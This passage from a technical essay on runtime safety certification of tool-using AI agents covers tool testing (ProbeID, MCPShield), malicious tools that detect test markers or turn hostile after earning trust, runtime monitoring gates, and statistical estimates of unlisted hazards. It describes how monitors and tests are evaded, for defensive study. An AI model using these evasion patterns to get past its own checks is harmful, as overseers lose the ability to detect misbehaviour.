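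A ProbeID record can reveal some of the drift that registry entries don't show, but it can't help with a tool the agent has just found, because no trusted record exists yet. Even when a record exists, it establishes only that the tool is still the one somebody approved, and that approval may have been wrong.

### What a test call cannot reveal

Test calls reveal only the behaviour they trigger. In the agent trial, two replaced tools differed from the originals only for inputs outside the stored set, and ProbeID always let them through. If the converter copies one invoice in a hundred at random, 64 test calls would have a 53 per cent chance of missing the copying (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). If it copies only invoices above 50,000 euros and no test call exceeds that amount, the tests would always miss the copying.

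Some harm never shows in a tool's responses. Chen and colleagues state that ProbeID cannot detect a tool that passes on data while giving correct answers, as the converter does. MCPShield's records could show the copying, but only if the server runs on the company's own machine. Zhou and colleagues limited their threat model to such servers, so it excludes the many remote servers in the registry.

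A tool may also detect that it is being tested. MCPShield marks its test calls as not real. If the server can read this marker, a malicious operator can program the server to behave well whenever the marker is present. Hiding the marker would help, but the server may still detect a test from unrealistic data, such as invented invoices.

The reply to these objections is that testing can be combined with other safeguards. Isolation limits the damage from behaviour that the tests did not trigger, and periodic review looks for later changes. Zhou and colleagues tested six models against servers that gain trust before turning malicious. Without protection, the models withstood none of these attacks, while with MCPShield they withstood between 79 and 98 per cent on average. But the review examines calls that have already happened, so it may come too late to stop a remote operator from copying an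 invoice.

Testing is also less useful for machines, because the test itself may cause the harm. For example, it would be unsafe to test whether a laser ignites enriched oxygen beside a patient. A robot can still test harmless guesses. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a household robot system in which a language model writes down guesses such as "there may be a plate in the fridge" or "this button may turn on the light". Each guess comes with a condition for checking it, for example that the robot stands at the open fridge. The robot checks the guesses its plan depends on as it acts, and makes a new plan if one proves wrong.

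HUME extends its list of objects and effects during operation, which a ConSert cannot do. But it generates guesses by comparing the goal with the robot's existing knowledge, so it searches for facts that the task needs. A danger that doesn't interfere with the task doesn't prompt a guess.

### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

An agent that can find hazards at runtime must at least notice when its surroundings differ from what it expects. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. Their program, AGNI, took a task that a model had solved, identified something the solution relied on, and changed it. For example, a folder that the agent expected to write to became read-only. The task remained solvable, but the agent was not told of the change. Seven models attempted both versions of each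 task:

| Set of tasks | Solved, original | Solved, changed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Some drop was inevitable because AGNI kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so how the agents failed is more informative. They often saw evidence of the change but did not work out its cause, and weaker agents repeated the failed approach and gave up early. When the instructions mentioned the change, the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss. Training on changed tasks also helped, including on new tasks.

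Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small model with 7 billion parameters, one by imitating examples and one by reinforcement learning, until each used a fixed set of tools almost perfectly. They then renamed tools, replaced their names with random codes, made them return nothing, or kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid the tool's use. Both versions got worse. The version trained on examples tended to rely on memorized names, and the version trained by reinforcement learning often failed to notice that a task had become impossible.

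Both experiments measured whether agents complete tasks, not whether they avoid harm. Spotting a hazard is probably harder in one respect, because a read-only folder produces an error message, but a converter that copies invoices still returns the correct rate. An agent that ignores visible errors is unlikely to investigate a call that seems to have succeeded.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can plan a path on which its arm touches nothing else and still pull the pitcher off the table. To prevent this, it has to notice the cord, look from another angle if the view is blocked, or ask the user. The paper also cites 30 trials with a four-legged robot that worked out its own safety rules from camera images. The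 remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct boundary.

### When the analyst has the same blind spots

If the same language model runs the agent and analyses its hazards, it may miss the same hazard in both roles. Using a different model may not help much, and a vote among models cannot correct an error they all share. All five of Iqbal's models missed the combined hazards. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than senior human experts did on all 18 questions.

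Suppose a person finds 70 per cent of the hazards in a system and a model finds 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, they find 85 per cent together (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). If the model finds only hazards that the person also finds, the total stays at 70 per cent.

Siddique argues that the order in which people and models work also matters, because an engineer who starts from a model's draft tends to think within its categories, spend most of the time checking what is there, and doubt any hazard the model did not mention. Managers may also allow less time because the draft appeared in minutes. Siddique recommends that people do their own analysis first and then ask the model to find gaps, or that both work separately and combine the results. Research on automation in other fields supports this theory, but Siddique did not test it on safety engineers. If it is right, runtime is an especially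 bad time for such a review, because a clerk with a payment waiting has no time for an independent analysis.

Fixed rules can check an agent's actions better than another model can. *OperAItor* (2026) simulates a chemical plant in which 18 fault scenarios end in a shutdown if nobody intervenes. An agent based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B reduced the shutdowns to 13 on its own, to 7 when software checked each of its actions against fixed rules, and only to 15 when a language model judged the actions. A stronger judge might do better, but the rules worked because engineers knew the plant and had listed which actions were permissible.

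### Would a certifier accept it?

No certifier appears to have approved a hazard analysis that a machine performed on its own during operation. The closest practical example is from nuclear engineering, where people remain in charge. In NRIC's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), experts accepted an AI-written first draft of a chapter and expected such drafts to halve the writing effort. They reviewed the chapter at design time, when no running system depended on the result.

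Before Rushby's search is used, a certifier could examine its environment model and solver, much as the certifier of a ConSert examines its formulas. Human experts would then write the models instead of analysing each combination. A language model has no comparable set of rules to inspect. Tetteh and colleagues record the model version, settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer. An auditor can use these records to trace how an analysis was produced, but they do not show that it is complete. Siddique concludes that certifiers should approve the whole process, including the people, instead of the tool.

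A company can also use the analysis in a way that requires little trust. Let F be the approved formula and h mean that the runtime analysis has reported a hazard. The new condition for operating is:

F′ = F ∧ ¬h

F′ can be true only if F is true, so the analysis can withdraw a permission but never grant one. If it misses a hazard, the system is no less safe than under the approved certificate. The drawback is unnecessary refusals, which could be frequent. If the agent stopped for every scenario in worksheets like those of Lee and colleagues, between 63 and 81 per cent of its stops would be for invalid reasons. The rule also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't true of a truck in a convoy.

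This one-way rule protects against unlisted hazards among partners the certificate already allows. It does not let the agent use a tool the certificate excludes, even though the agent searched the registry to find such a tool. If the agent treats a passed test as permission, any hazard the test misses again leads to a wrong permission.

Limits on effects make that risk easier to accept. The company could let the runtime analysis decide whether a new converter may receive the two currency codes and the date. The list of permitted effects already lets anyone have these, so a mistake would do little harm. Sending the converter an invoice would still require a person's approval, whatever the analysis concluded.

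## Can the risk from unlisted tools and hazards be measured?

None of the methods so far can show that a list is complete. A certificate might instead estimate how much the list leaves out, for example by stating a 4 per cent chance that the next tool is of a kind the agent has never encountered. Statisticians have known how to estimate such chances since the 1950s, and the car industry has a standard that calls for evidence about dangers nobody has identified yet.

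### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 26262 covers faults, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway.

Under ISO 21448, engineers classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one. To find the unknown ones, they explore real traffic and run fleets of test cars for long periods. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, explains that any unknown hazardous scenario found in testing becomes a known one, which engineers can then deal with. The engineers also estimate how likely a car is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown, and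 judge whether that likelihood is small enough. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer monitors them to see whether the estimate was right.

In this scheme, the currency converter that keeps copies of invoices is an unknown hazardous scenario.

According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require a numerical estimate of risk.

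*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) uses a universe with two planets to explain why the unknown part is so hard to handle. More observations make the predicted orbits more accurate. But if there is an unknown third planet, the model is wrong, and better measurements of the other two do not correct it until one of them moves in a way the model cannot explain. Gansch and Adee argue that developers of self-driving cars can never completely disregard this kind of ignorance. They want the safety case to show how developers have addressed it, and they consider observing cars in use better suited to this than building in safeguards beforehand.

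### The chance of meeting something new

Suppose the invoice agent has searched for tools 1,000 times, and its engineers have sorted the tools it found into kinds. Some kinds turned up hundreds of times, and 40 turned up only once. The simplest way to estimate each kind's probability is to divide its count by 1,000. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so any kind that has not appeared yet gets a probability of zero, which is the closed-world assumption in statistical form.

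I. J. Good published a better estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea, which came out of their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n the number of encounters, the Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

This works because, if we remove one encounter from the sample, its kind is missing from the other 999 only if the agent met that kind exactly once. That is true of 40 encounters in 1,000, so the next encounter should be of a new kind about as often.

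The estimate is useful here because it requires neither a list of the missing kinds nor their number. But it is not very precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n encounters. With 1,000 encounters, the typical error is up to 2.5 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the engineers count each server as its own kind, perhaps 300 of the 1,000 encounters are with servers seen only once, and the estimate rises to 30 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) showed this effect with 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fell into 14 kinds. Sorting them by sensor tilt and intensity of movement as well produced 78 kinds, and a larger share of the data belonged to kinds with few examples.

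Pal and colleagues also reported that about 95 per cent of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples, both in sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions. The two figures agree partly because the researchers divided the sensor data much more finely for this comparison, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure. They also calculated the 95 per cent from shares in the sample, so these results leave out kinds that never appeared.

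The greater difficulty for a safety certificate is that engineers sort tools by what they can see. They would put the converter that copies invoices in the exchange-rate category with hundreds of legitimate ones, so it would not raise the estimate. The 4 per cent is only the chance of encountering an unlisted kind of tool. To estimate the chance of an unlisted kind of hazard, somebody would have to investigate every encounter thoroughly enough to notice the hazard.

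### What a clean record proves

Another approach is to count accidents instead of kinds. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 payments and none has caused harm. If the true chance of harm is p per payment, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves:

p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

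By the rule of three, if 1,000 payments cause no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.3 per cent, or three in every 1,000. To show that harm occurs less than once in a million payments, the company would need about 3 million payments without harm, which would take 41 years at 200 payments a day.

An example in an annex to ISO 21448 uses the same formula to calculate how far test cars must drive. If a system may brake by mistake at most once in a million kilometres, the cars must drive about 3 million kilometres without a single such event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula assumes the events are independent and occur at a constant rate.

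Directly proving that injuries are rare takes far too much driving, so the annex breaks the risk into steps. Suppose the acceptable rate is one injury in 100 million kilometres. Suppose also that another car is close behind in one out of ten mistaken brakings, that its driver fails to react in one of ten such cases, and that one in ten of the resulting collisions injures somebody. The system may then brake by mistake once in 100,000 kilometres. Showing this takes 300,000 kilometres of driving without braking by mistake, instead of 300 million without an injury.

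Putze and colleagues objected that several different errors can lead to the same injury, and that the intermediate probabilities depend on the car. A car that uses motorways more often, for instance, will meet more trucks. They proposed adding up the probabilities over every combination of triggering condition, faulty behaviour and dangerous event. Their formula is valid only if the injury never happens in a way missing from the set of known combinations, so a calculation meant to measure what the list leaves out still relies on the closed-world assumption.

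The rule of three works without such a list, but it depends on somebody noticing the accidents. If the company would discover only one leaked invoice in ten, a clean record of 1,000 payments puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 3 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. For the converter, the chance of discovery may be close to zero, which would make the limit meaningless.

### Three layers and a lower bound

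A runtime certificate for an agent would have to combine several uncertain checks. In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their contracts pair assumptions with guarantees, as ContrAgent's do, but each guarantee comes with a probability.

Their example is a robot in a care home. A carer tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anybody who is resting. A language model turns this into a plan, which must pass three layers:

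- The **user layer** checks the plan before the robot does anything. It rejects a plan that breaks the rules or does not do what the carer asked, such as one that sends the robot into a room during a rest period.
- The **operational layer** is a gate that checks whether the current situation lies in the certified domain, the set of conditions for which the robot has approval. If staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in room 15, the gate blocks that visit. It lets the robot use a dim corridor, but only at limited speed.
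- The **functional layer** monitors the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its way and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer guarantees what the next one needs. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, nobody knows whether room 15 is free until the robot's sensors report it. For the invoice agent, the gate would check whether a tool and the data sent to it are within the approved set, and rules enforced on each call could serve as the third layer.

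If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three do so has a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With three layers at 0.99 each, the bound is 0.97. Each layer fails in 1 per cent of tasks, and in the worst case these are different tasks, so 3 per cent go wrong. The bound does not require the failures to be independent. If they tend to coincide, fewer tasks go wrong and the system is safer than the bound indicates.

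The bound falls quickly when the layers are less reliable. Bensalem and colleagues chose 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 as plausible values based on published tests of similar components, and those values give a bound of only 0.77. If the gate's reliability drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back to 0.73. Even a bound of 0.97 would permit up to six failures a day in an agent that handles 200 invoices daily.

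### Why the probabilities are hard to obtain

Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments and consider estimating these probabilities an open problem. The usual formulas require independent trials, but each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it, and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Some statistical methods tolerate some dependence, but none yet covers all the difficulties.

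The uncertainties also add up, so if engineers know each of the three probabilities to within 1 percentage point, they know the bound only to within 3. If several layers use the same language model, their failures may coincide so often that the bound is too low to approve a system that is safe enough. When the developer replaces the model, the engineers have to measure everything again.

The gate matters most for unlisted tools. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models without a special checker failed to recognise 12 per cent of questions outside their assigned domain, and 71 per cent when the questions were deceptively reworded. If these rates applied to tools, and 4 per cent of encounters were with unlisted tools, an unlisted tool would go undetected in about 0.5 per cent of encounters, or 2.8 per cent with deceptive descriptions. A purpose-built gate should do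 better, but it would still admit the converter, which looks like an ordinary exchange-rate service.

The scheme also covers only single agents. When an agent finds another agent in a directory, the second agent's messages can mislead the first even if no single message contains a harmful instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified person, but they have not worked it out. They call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

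### How often is not how bad

Risk depends on severity as well as probability, and the Good-Turing estimate gives only a probability. Suppose 4 per cent of encounters are with a new kind of tool. If each of these costs the company 10 euros of a clerk's time, the average cost over all encounters is 0.40 euros. If one in a thousand of these new-tool encounters also causes a loss of 1 million euros, the average rises by 40 euros, but the estimate is still 4 per cent.

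Pal and colleagues proposed multiplying the probability of each under-represented kind by a weight for its consequences. In their illustration, walking has a weight of 0.2 and a fall has a weight of 1. Choosing these weights required knowing what walking and falling are, so nobody can choose a weight for a kind of tool that has never been seen.

### A sample from a changing registry

All these estimates depend on future encounters resembling those in the sample. That is doubtful for a registry that gains nearly 200 servers a day and whose listed tools may change without notice. A sample provides little evidence about kinds of tools invented after it was taken.

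Software testers have met a milder version of this problem. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and estimates the chance that the next random input will reveal a new one. The testing program adds inputs that reveal new behaviours to the collection from which it generates others, so each discovery changes the odds of the next. This distorted the estimates considerably at first, but less as discoveries became rarer. New kinds of tool may not become rarer in the same way.

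Popov argued that using a single accident rate per mile for self-driving cars can make predictions too optimistic, because road conditions vary. The invoice agent's conditions also vary with its own behaviour, because a new language model may choose different tools from the same registry.

Repeated use can also hide new kinds. If the agent finds an unfamiliar tool and calls it once for each of 50 invoices, that kind appears 50 times in a count of calls. The Good-Turing estimate uses only kinds that appear once, so it would not count this one as new. Engineers should therefore count the agent's tool choices rather than its calls. This leaves far fewer data points, perhaps 20 choices in 1,000 calls.

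### Publishers who choose their moment

A hostile publisher does not appear at random. Someone who wants the company's invoices can register a converter under a familiar type, return accurate rates for the first 1,000 calls, and then start copying the invoices. The sample would contain no new kind and no accident, so both estimates would be reassuring. More data would not help, because the publisher can wait longer before copying anything.

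The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards such as fog and badly placed road signs, which do not adapt to a test programme. It excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves them to a separate standard. Its statistical part therefore carries over much better to non-malicious tools with unforeseen effects than to malicious tools, which can adapt to testing.

### Where a figure still helps

The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for predicting refusals than harm. If the certificate excludes every unlisted type, and the agent looks for a tool once per invoice, a 4 per cent estimate means about 8 of 200 invoices a day will go to a clerk. Managers can decide whether that is acceptable, and engineers can consider adding the 40 kinds seen once to the next version of the list. An error of 2 percentage points either way would change the clerk's workload by four invoices a day.

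The company can also repeat the estimate every month and review its hazard analysis if the figure rises sharply. With 1,000 encounters a month, a rise from 4 to 5 per cent could easily be chance, but a rise to 15 per cent would suggest that the agent's surroundings have changed.

A 30 per cent chance of meeting an unlisted kind of tool or hazard is a good reason to withhold approval for unsupervised operation, but a 1 per cent chance is not a good reason to grant it, because defining kinds more coarsely lowers the figure without making the agent any safer. Pal and colleagues therefore treat figures based on coarse kinds as lower bounds.

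A probability can support approval when the harm can be detected and its size is limited. Suppose the company applies the 2 per cent limit on new exchange rates, which caps the loss on a 10,000-euro invoice at 200 euros. It also compares every payment with official rates afterwards, so it will notice each error above a set size. After 1,000 payments without such an error, the rule of three puts the expected loss from such errors at no more than 0.60 euros per payment, provided conditions stay the same. The estimate would not hold if a hostile converter began cheating on every payment, but the converter could not take more than 200 euros each time. For copied invoices, the company has neither a complete count nor a limit on the loss.
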